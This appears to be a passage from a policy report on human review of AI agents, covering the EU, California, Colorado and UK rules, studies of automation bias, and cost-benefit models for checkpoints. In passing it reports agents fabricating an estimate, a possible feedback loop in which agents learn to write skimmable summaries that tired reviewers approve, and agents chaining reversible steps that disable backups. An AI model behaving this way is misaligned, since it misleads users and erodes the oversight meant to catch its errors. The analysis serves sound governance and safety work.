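The European Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover them. Gardhouse and Oueslati also accept that the Act can apply to agents. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating their safety. Its answer does not explain what a safe state is for an agent that has already done something irreversible.

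### Human review in California and Colorado

The American laws focus on decisions about people and specify in more detail what the reviewer must do with a particular case. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* describes SB 947, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) covers California's separate rules on automated decision-making technology and Colorado's SB 26-189.

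| Law | Decisions covered | What a human must do | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 947 | Disciplining and dismissing employees | Corroborate the decision when the employer relies primarily on the system's output | 1 July 2027 |
| California automated-decision rules | Significant decisions in employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare | Understand and evaluate the output, consider relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
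| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions that a system materially influences | Reconsider an adverse decision on request, to the extent commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |

SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on an automated decision system (ADS) to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. That person may use "the data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews.

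The law lets reviewers choose their evidence, so they can end up checking a decision against the same data that produced it. For example, warehouse software might give a worker a low productivity score because the worker's scanner keeps losing its connection. A reviewer who checks only the scanner records will find few scans and confirm the score. Asking the worker would reveal the fault, but the law does not require this.

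The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the supermarket must give its recruiter authority but may still overrule her.

The employee can also help expose a careless review. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the employer must tell her that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. She can then request a description of the data about her. The warehouse worker knows her scanner was faulty, so she is much better placed than an inspector to notice that nobody checked. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law.

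These requirements depend on the employer admitting that it relied "primarily" on the system, and the statute does not define "primarily". An employer can claim that a manager also considered other factors, and then it owes the worker neither corroboration nor a notice. An inspector could test the claim by comparing many decisions. If managers dismissed nearly everyone below a certain score and nobody above it, the other factors probably made little difference.

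SB 947 does not apply to hiring, so it would not cover the supermarket's recruitment agent. A broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring and independent contractors.

California's automated-decision rules cover hiring, but only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer may therefore avoid duties under the rules if its recruiter really evaluates each ranking and can change it. In some cases, a business that offers a human appeal process also doesn't have to let people opt out of automated decisions. These provisions reward genuine review, but they give employers an equally strong reason to list a qualified person as the reviewer of decisions she barely looks at.

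The definition of a reviewer at least helps an inspector decide what to ask. The inspector can ask a recruiter to explain a score, describe what else they considered, and show a case in which they changed the result. A recruiter who cannot explain the score fails the test, however many approvals they have logged. But the test can miss rushed reviews, since a recruiter may be able to explain a score after spending only eight seconds on each applicant.

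Colorado's review happens after the decision and only if the affected person asks for it, so it takes much less staff time. If the supermarket's agent rejects 1,900 of its 2,000 applicants and 5% of those ask for reconsideration, a recruiter who spends 20 minutes on each case needs about 32 hours. Reviewing every rejection beforehand at the same pace would take about 633 hours. But Colorado's approach misses applicants who don't know that the agent made a mistake or who have already taken another job. The law requires a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome, which should help some of them decide whether to ask.

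The phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable" could defeat the purpose of a common minimum. If regulators judge reasonableness by what similar firms do, the required level of review will fall as the industry cuts back. The supermarket could point to five competitors that don't reconsider rejections and argue that it can't afford to either. If regulators judge reasonableness by the likely harm to the applicant and the cost of reconsidering, the phrase might excuse firms only from reviewing trivial decisions.

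Colorado requires developers to provide documentation on appropriate human review, and both developers and deployers must keep compliance records for three years. An inspector could compare the documentation with what the deployer did and check whether reviewers ever reversed a decision. Such inspections may be delayed, because a federal court order temporarily bars the state's attorney general from enforcing the law.

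### British regulators and personal agents

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) consists of four British regulators, responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual users. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators want businesses to consider how a user gives an agent permission to act, who is responsible when something goes wrong, and how the user can put it right.

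The DRCF (2026) followed the statement with a letter to ministers on 16 November. According to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the DRCF asks firms in the letter to contact regulators early, meet the applicable requirements before launch, and assess later product changes against those requirements. In the article's own view, an update that reduces human oversight can alter the legal analysis even if the product's purpose stays the same. This matters because a provider might launch a shopping agent that asks before every purchase, then switch the prompts off six months later to keep up with a rival's quicker agent.

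The regulators have already used this approach with Meta's personal agent, Muse. Meta amended its consumer terms after discussions with the competition regulator, and agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Ongoing reports could reveal a decline in oversight that a single inspection would miss, if they include a measure such as the share of purchases that users approve.

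The financial regulator demands more of the firms it supervises. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms must show they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. Responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if another company supplied the agent. An inspector can therefore ask a bank to demonstrate its controls instead of having to prove that they don't work, though she still has to decide what counts as a convincing demonstration.

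The regulators have published little on that point. Their March 2026 discussion paper, summarized in Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, said that human involvement in decisions with legal or significant consequences must be real and not a rubber stamp, but they also said the paper was not policy. Malcolm (2026) writes for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that firms must be able to demonstrate, on an ongoing basis, that they comply with data protection law. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, which could specify the evidence a firm needs to show that its reviewers assess decisions before approving them.

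## Whether mandatory human review makes systems safer

A law that requires human review reduces harm only if an AI system with a reviewer makes fewer serious mistakes than the same system without one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experimental studies of people working with AI, done before agents became common. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, and worsened them when the AI was better.

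Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the pattern matches the 2024 result, and the two analyses share almost no studies.

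These averages aren't enough to decide whether to require review. A mandate adds a person to an agent, so the result should be compared with the agent working alone, even on tasks where people do better than the agent. The averages also measure general performance, which could fall even as review makes a firm much safer, for example if a reviewer spoils ten decent drafts but stops one ruinous payment.

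### A thousand actions

Suppose the kitchen distributor's agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which are errors. The clerk catches 60% of the errors, about the rate in Yan's experiment, and wrongly blocks 2% of the sound actions. She blocks 6 errors and about 20 of the 990 sound actions, and lets 4 errors through. More than three-quarters of the actions she blocks are sound.

If an error does harm H and a wrongly blocked action does harm W, review prevents 6H of harm and causes 19.8W, ignoring wages. Review helps only if an error is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked action. The clerk should review payments, because paying €4,000 into a fraudster's account is far worse than paying a supplier two days late. Reviewing the agent's email filing does more harm than good, because a misfiled email is about as bad as an unsorted one.

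Counting wages raises the break-even cost of an error. At three minutes per action and €25 an hour, the clerk's time costs €1,250. If each wrongly blocked payment costs €10, review costs €1,448 in total and saves money only if the average error costs more than €241.

More generally, if a share p of actions are errors, and the reviewer catches a share c of errors and blocks a share f of sound actions, H must be more than (1 − p)f/(pc) times W. The table changes one number at a time. Yan's participants who had to approve each action let through 94.1% of the actions the task required, so they blocked 5.9%. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command.

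| Case | Errors caught | Sound actions blocked | How many times more an error must cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 6 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Reviewer blocks 5.9% of sound actions | 6 | 58 | 9.7 |
| Reviewer catches 13.6% of errors | 1.4 | 20 | 15 |
| Agent makes 1 error in 1,000 | 0.6 | 20 | 33 |

The last row shows that a better agent makes review harder to justify even if the reviewer stays just as good. The calculation also assumes that she is equally likely to catch large and small errors. If she catches the €40,000 mistakes and misses the €40 ones, review is worth more than the table suggests.

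### Reviewers miss errors

The argument from automation bias is that agents are usually right, so people come to trust them and check their work less. People also check less when checking takes effort. In both cases, they miss the rare error.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with basic Python skills six programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code failed the automated checks, and in two the code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the hidden defect in only 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. Across both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore little help in judging whether they have caught a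 defect. The time they spent was a better guide. They took 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards all code.

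Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to habit, arguing that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. That inference is weak because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and the study did not measure whether the code improved. The results could reflect careless reviewers, better agents, or both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a labeling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a more favorable view of AI.

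Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, gives a similar account in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He says people asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and soon a poor one. He compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false alarms. He offers no data, and Amazon sells AI services that customers would find more convenient with fewer approvals.

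Missed errors can't by themselves make a system less safe than it would be without review, because a clerk who catches 28% of errors still catches some that would otherwise go through. Automation bias reduces safety only if the review leads someone else to take more risk or changes the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests how the agent might change. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The paper presents this as a potential feedback loop and does not test it.

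Reviewers can also improve. In the second round of the coding experiment, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects (51%), up from 28% in the first round. Practice may account for some of this improvement, since there was no comparison group that went without feedback.

### Reviewers overrule correct outputs

A reviewer can also make results worse by overriding the agent. If the agent is right more often than she is when they disagree, and she can't tell when it is wrong, each override makes the result worse on average. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found where AI outperformed people fit this argument, although people can also worsen a stronger AI's results in other ways, such as by asking it the wrong question. Studies of doctors who use diagnostic AI test the argument more directly.

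The argument works better for questions with a correct answer, such as whether two invoices are duplicates, than for questions of permission. One of the required actions in Yan's experiment was booking an airport ride. A participant who blocked it may have wanted to choose the ride herself, and an agent can't be more accurate than its user about what the user wants.

The clerk's two kinds of mistake also differ in cost. She can release a wrongly blocked payment tomorrow, but she may never recover one that she wrongly approved. So she can be worth employing even if most of her interventions are wrong, as in the 1,000-action example.

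Changing the reviewer's job might help more than telling her to defer to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI performed better together when they handled different parts of a task. They warn that this pattern is exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Review gives false assurance and shifts blame

Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules help agencies justify adopting systems they should reject. In Green's account, reviewers don't reliably prevent harm, but officials and the public believe they do, so agencies adopt flawed systems or examine them less closely. When something goes wrong, the agency can say that a person was in charge.

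The 1,000-action example shows how review could be counterproductive. Review reduces the errors that go through from 10 to 4 per 1,000 actions. If the owner finds this reassuring and gives the agent 3,000 actions, 12 errors go through, which is more than the original 10. The total is higher whenever the agent's workload grows more than two and a half times. But staff would have made some mistakes on the extra 2,000 actions too, so the firm is worse off only if they would have made fewer than two.

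The clerk may also become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. This is unfair to the clerk and can make the system less safe. If she takes the blame for a fraudulent payment, the provider has less reason to fix the prompt that hid the new account number, and the next clerk will see the same prompt.

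Providers can encourage this in how they describe their products. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control." Passi and Singh object that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that neither effect follows from the review itself. Lawmakers could require review and still hold the provider and deployer liable, and could require testing before anyone relies on a reviewer. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price make a similar argument that lawmakers who worry about a machine's weaknesses too often just add a person, and should instead regulate the person and machine as one system. Green's third premise is also an empirical claim. To test it, a researcher would need to find out how many agencies would have rejected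 a flawed system if they couldn't have pointed to a reviewer.

Amazon's approach, which Brandwine calls "accountability end to end", does not assume that someone approves each step. Every agent has its own identity, and logs record that it acted on behalf of a named employee. If the agent writes a script that causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible. That should make employees think harder about which permissions to grant. But it could create another crumple zone if an employee has to use a particular agent whose permissions somebody else designed.

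### Supervising without practicing erodes skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. Operators lose skills they don't use, and they lose track of what the system is doing. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

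Their conclusion holds only if reviewers need skill to catch errors, skill fades without practice, and review provides too little practice to maintain it. The coding experiment supports the first premise. Beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents were no better at finding defects than those who rarely did, so supervising agents doesn't seem to substitute for knowing how to program.

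Evidence on fading skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who use language models to write essays, but writing with AI is a different task from reviewing an agent. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said her coding skills were "getting rusty". *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice a missing clause. Such a loss seems plausible, but none of the experiments described here lasted as long as two years.

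Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that requiring review reduces safety. The clerk lost practice because the agent took over the invoices, and she would practice even less if the distributor abolished her review. The premises do show that a mandate may lose value over time. If her catch rate fell from 60% to 35%, she would stop 3.5 errors per 1,000 actions instead of 6, and an error would have to do 5.7 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked action for review to help.

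Training may prevent the decline, as it does for pilots, who regularly fly without autopilot. *The Safeguard That's Eating Itself* (2026), a guest article by an AI company published by techUK, accepts the comparison but argues that airlines rebuilt their training because crashes were too terrifying to ignore. A slight drop in the accuracy of a back-office agent is much harder to see than a crash, so nobody may notice that the reviewers need training.

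### Delay withholds a safer system

Mandatory review can lead to deaths or financial losses if it delays an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose a firm handles 1,000 actions a month. Its staff make 30 errors a month, an unreviewed agent would make 10, and an agent with a reviewer would let 4 through. If the mandate delays the agent by a year while the firm hires reviewers and writes procedures, the staff will make 240 more errors in that year than the unreviewed agent would have. Once the reviewed agent is running, it prevents 6 more errors a month than the unreviewed one would, so the firm needs 40 months to make up the difference.

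The conclusion holds only if the agent is safer than people at that job, the mandate causes the delay, and the firm has no quicker way to reduce errors. The evidence for the first condition is indirect. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks and performed about as well as they did on creation tasks. Those were controlled experiments, and a system that performs better on average may still occasionally make a mistake that no clerk would make, such as paying the same invoice fifty times.

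The delay might also be short. The distributor already employs a clerk who could start reviewing payments on Monday, and a cautious owner might buy the agent sooner if someone will be checking it. If the mandate causes only a one-month delay, the 40-month figure falls to about three months.

Waiting for human review is a more serious problem when harm grows by the minute. If an agent needs approval to disconnect an infected computer, the attacker has more time. According to The Next Web, a Google Cloud executive said in April that cyber defense had moved from having a human in the loop to being led by AI and overseen by humans. A mandate could avoid this delay by letting the agent disconnect the computer at once and requiring a person to decide whether to reconnect it.

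### What might make review work

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies but report no test of them. Some would change how a reviewer decides. She might record her own judgment before seeing the agent's, answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind, or review a finished batch of related actions together. Others would change her working conditions, including breaks, rotation, regular practice without the agent, and an end to productivity targets that penalize careful checking. They also want to prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

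Passi and Singh put more weight on what the provider builds. They want users to be able to click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. Their fieldwork also suggests that a small, well-chosen cue can be more useful than a complete log. One researcher checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The lines should rise and fall alternately, so he could tell at a glance if something had gone badly wrong. But the plot did not show labels that were off by a single frame, and using it required knowing how flies walk.

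People who supervise agents have begun to devise their own remedies. In Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced developers described setting limits in advance, planning the work jointly with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. If a mandate counted only final approvals, the developers' earlier oversight would not count toward compliance.

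*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes tests of some changes to an agent's interface. The researchers first watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out the price of visits to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway.

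The researchers then gave 12 people three kinds of summary to check. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people who accepted wrong answers said that the process looked reasonable. This suggests that showing reviewers more of an agent's reasoning may not be enough for them to catch its errors. However, each format was tested on different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the improvement.

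The checklist also took longer, averaging 525 seconds per answer compared with 391 for the flowchart. At these rates, using the checklist in the 1,000-action example would take about 37 more hours and catch 2.6 more errors, or about 14 hours per additional error caught. That time would be well spent on preventing misdirected payments of €4,000, but not on preventing misfiled emails. Reserving the checklist for high-stakes or irreversible actions would avoid most of the extra work.

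Warnings may wear off quickly. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, and participants who had seen a visible failure earlier did no better overall than those who had not. Still, the result is some reason to doubt that annual training on automation bias would keep a clerk alert all year.

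Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates beside data on later defects. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employees may learn to score well on the measure without checking properly.

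Regulators could also use planted errors to judge whether a particular mandate is worth keeping, because planted errors measure the catch rate used in the 1,000-action calculation. A precise estimate requires a large test. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, while catching 120 of 200 narrows the range to between 53% and 67%. But planting 200 errors among a few thousand actions would make errors far more common than usual, and reviewers look harder when they expect errors. The firm would therefore have to spread the test over many months to learn how well its reviewer performs on an ordinary day.

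## Matching checkpoints to the stakes and reversibility of an action

Reviewing every action is expensive and tires the reviewer, so most proposals place checkpoints only before actions that could do serious harm or that nobody can undo. Article 14 of the AI Act similarly requires oversight in proportion to risk. But a firm that wants fewer checkpoints will interpret "serious" and "undo" to suit itself, so a minimum standard for all firms needs definitions that an inspector can apply.

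### Defining stakes and reversibility

The stakes of an action are the total loss it would cause if it were wrong and nobody corrected it, including losses to people outside the firm. Its reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo its effects.

Suppose a wrong action would cause a loss of L, and someone notices in time with probability q. Undoing the action costs k and removes a share r of the loss. The expected loss is then L − q(rL − k). This is zero if someone is certain to notice and can undo everything for free, and L if nobody can undo anything.

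A hypothetical property manager has an agent that files documents, writes to tenants and pays contractors. The agent deletes a folder of inspection photos that would cost $2,000 to replace. A backup is kept for 30 days, and there is a 90% chance that someone notices the deletion in that time. If they do, they can recover 95% of the folder's value for $20 of staff time. The expected loss is therefore $308. If nobody has tested the backup, or the agent can also delete it, the expected loss is closer to $2,000.

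Sent emails are harder to classify. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written for organizations that deploy agents and published by the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action, alongside making payments and permanently deleting data. But the effects of an email may still be reversible after someone has read it. If the agent quotes a tenant the wrong rent three weeks before it is due, a correction the same day removes nearly all the harm. If it emails one tenant's bank statements to another, a correction achieves very little. A rule that treats every email alike will therefore either waste time on reviewing routine reminders or let the agent send bank statements without review.

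Suppose the manager's bank allows it to recall a payment within 24 hours for a $50 fee, and the agent sends $20,000 to the wrong contractor. If a bookkeeper checks the account every morning and catches 70% of such errors in time, the expected loss falls to $6,035. If she checks it once a month, she will nearly always be too late. How reversible a payment is therefore depends on how often the firm checks its account, as well as on the bank's rules. Even a daily check may not help if the money went to a thief who emptied the receiving account within an hour.

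Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result. Suppose the agent is told to free up storage. It moves old leases to an archive, turns off the archive's backup, and shortens its retention period from a year to a week. Anyone could reverse each step on the day it happens, but a week later the leases are gone and no copy exists. A checkpoint triggered by the word "delete" would miss this, so the checkpoint should apply to any step that removes a means of recovery, such as turning off the backup.

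### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile when the probability of an error, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer catches it and the loss avoided by catching it, exceeds the cost of the review. The loss avoided includes only what would remain after later corrections, because people would have fixed some errors without the review.

Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, a clerk catches 60% of the errors, and each review costs $2, or four minutes of her time at $30 an hour. Reviewing an action that could lose $50 has an expected benefit of $0.30, so it isn't worth doing. For a $20,000 loss, the benefit is $120. The break-even loss is about $333, so the clerk should skip the folder with a good backup and review the folder without one. She should also review the $20,000 payment even if the bookkeeper checks the account every morning, since the benefit is still about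 $36. That estimate is somewhat high, because the errors the clerk catches may be the same easy ones the bookkeeper would have caught.

If the clerk also blocks 2% of sound actions and each delay costs $10, the break-even loss rises slightly, to about $366.

The case for mandating review is that the firm may not bear the whole loss. If the $20,000 loss falls on a tenant whose bank statements reached a thief, and the firm bears only 1% of it, the firm's expected benefit from review is $1.20. It will therefore skip a $2 review that would have saved people $120 on average.

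Making the firm pay more of the loss could also work. If it bore more than 1.7% of the loss, the $2 review would be in its interest. But the firm might still choose too cheap a review. Suppose a $20 review would catch 90% of errors. It costs $18 more and prevents another $60 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A firm that bears 2% of the loss would save only $1.20 by spending that extra $18, so it will stick with the cheaper review. A mandate that requires "a review" without specifying its quality would also let the firm choose the cheaper one.

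### Who classifies actions and who can relax a checkpoint

IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and anything else the user chooses. Unusual behavior, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median, warrants a checkpoint because it is more likely to be a mistake. If 5% of payments to new bank accounts are wrong, the break-even loss falls from $333 to $67.

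The deploying organization decides which actions fall under these headings. The launch notice from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes the framework as guidance, so an organization doesn't break any rule by misclassifying an action.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a more formal system for banks whose agents write software, drawing on a Bank of Thailand policy that lists functions in which a person must take part. The table compares these proposals with the practices of two companies in IMDA's case studies: Dayos, which automates office work, and Tencent, with its coding agent CodeBuddy.

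| Proposal or practice | Who classifies | Where a person takes part | Who can relax the requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDA | The deployer | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, plus the user's own choices | The deployer |
| Dayos | Dayos, by type of IT request | An engineer approves fixes of moderate severity; people handle the most serious requests themselves | Dayos |
| Tencent's CodeBuddy | Tencent sets the defaults | File edits, system commands and network requests | The user or the user's organization |
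| Kang | Software applying fixed rules | Releases of most code that affects customers or regulated functions | Compliance staff, after a clean record |
| Bank of Thailand | The central bank | Approving credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals and transfers | The central bank |

IMDA describes user-defined checkpoints as an addition to the organization's own. For example, a user might ask to approve purchases above a certain amount. CodeBuddy's users can also loosen the defaults, which reduces needless prompts on a prototype but makes it easy for a hurried programmer to avoid needed checks. Default checkpoints guarantee a minimum level of oversight only if users can tighten but not loosen them.

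Dayos scores each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. Dayos considers these requests fully reversible and audits a sample every two weeks. That rating seems too optimistic for password resets. An engineer can reset a password again in a minute, but can't undo a theft from the account if the first request came from an impostor.

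Several researchers have also published scales of autonomy. Anthropic cites one by Feng, McDonald and Zhang with five levels, from the user as operator to the user as observer. IMDA uses four, from an agent that proposes every action for approval to one that a person only observes. These scales help people describe how much autonomy an agent has, but they don't show which level suits a task. The property manager's agent might need one level for filing documents and another for paying contractors.

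### Kang's rules and the Bank of Thailand's list

Kang classifies each coding task by its regulatory importance, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity. If the code affects a function that the regulator considers strategic, a person approves both the plan and the release. For most other code that affects customers, a person approves only the release. The rest goes out automatically, with monitoring.

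Reversibility changes the level of oversight in this system only for code that affects customers indirectly, so an internal task that permanently destroys records could go ahead without approval. Kang claims that increasing a risk never reduces oversight, but the published algorithm doesn't guarantee this. It assigns customer-facing tasks to the middle level before it checks for uncertain classifications, which it sends to the strictest level. A customer-facing task can therefore get less oversight than an equally uncertain internal one.

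Under Kang's rules, a type of task can move to a lighter level after at least 20 consecutive clean releases with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5%, and approval from compliance staff. Granting autonomy based on a track record resembles the staged release of medical AI, but 20 releases is a small sample. An agent that makes an error in 10% of releases has a 12% chance of producing 20 clean ones in a row, and it takes about 300 consecutive clean releases to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%. The rejection rate is also a poor test, because a reviewer who approves everything has a rejection rate of zero. IMDA treats a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Kang does suggest tracking how long reviews take, which would expose the most careless reviewers.

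The Bank of Thailand's approach leaves the firm less room to interpret, because it is much harder for a bank to dispute that something is a transfer than that it is "high-stakes". But the list covers $20 transfers as well as $2 million ones. Having a person approve every $20 transfer would cost more than the errors do, though the policy, as Kang describes it, accepts human oversight as an alternative to direct participation.

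Sources disagree on whether the policy is binding. Kang says it requires human involvement. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) calls the document released on 12 September 2025 voluntary. Digital Policy Alert's *Bank of Thailand closes consultation on draft Policy on Risk Management* likewise says the draft provides guidelines. If the policy is voluntary, a Thai bank that ignores the list can still undercut one that follows it.

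### Dual approval in banking

Banks and their business customers already use checkpoints that depend on the stakes. Under dual approval, one employee enters a payment, and the software blocks it until a different employee approves it. Firms often reserve this for payments above a set amount or for changes to a supplier's bank details. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and the second employee can also catch typing errors.

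Kang applies the same principle to agents by forbidding the agent that writes code from approving its release. The property manager could similarly let its agent enter payments and have a clerk release them. But if two people used to handle each payment, only one now checks it, because the agent has replaced the other. The clerk also needs to see the invoice itself, because if she sees only the agent's summary, she will approve any account number the agent has copied wrongly. If a second agent approves the payments instead and runs on the same model, it may misread the invoice in the same way as the first.

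Dual approval has weaknesses even when both approvers are people. The second employee may sign because she trusts the first. Staff can also split a large payment into several that fall below the threshold, so firms add daily limits.

### Data from deployed agents

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy is the most detailed public evidence on how people supervise agents at work. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt more often. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the settings to suit their preferences. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with people relaxing oversight because the agent had improved,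 but the staff of an AI company are not typical users.

A separate sample covers 998,481 tool calls by customers who build their own agents on Claude. The study classed 0.8% of these calls, about 8,000, as irreversible. At $2 each, reviewing those would cost $16,000, compared with $2 million for reviewing every call. This is a strong argument for selective checkpoints, but the 0.8% figure can mislead. If irreversible calls were spread at random, about a third of all tasks with 50 calls would contain at least one. The study also examined each call in isolation, so it could not detect a series of reversible steps with an irreversible result. The actions that lost the property manager's leases, for example, might all have been classed as reversible.

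Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from checking Claude's classifications against the underlying data by hand. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, but Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. But customers may also review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from tests either. Claude gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading an average risk score of only 2.2 out of 10, and Anthropic doesn't know whether any of the trades took place.

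Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code pauses to ask a question more than twice as often on highly complex tasks as on very simple ones. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting, while 35% were to offer a choice of approaches. These pauses are useful, but they depend on the agent recognizing that it might be wrong. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, suggests that the level of oversight should adjust to risk, confidence and context. The same concern applies, because an agent that is confidently wrong would get less oversight when it needed more.

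Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reports that its automated classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it screens. The classifier screens only actions that existing permissions and isolated test environments don't already cover. When it blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and can try something safer, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use this screening. The figures show that a firm can keep interruptions rare, but not how many harmful actions the classifier let through.

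Anthropic concludes that it is too early to mandate specific forms of oversight, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would lose sales if its agents became slower to use, but its data support the claim about approving every action. They provide much less evidence about a rule covering only actions that could cause large, irreversible losses, because the study didn't measure how much harm approvals prevented.

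### Misclassified and divided actions

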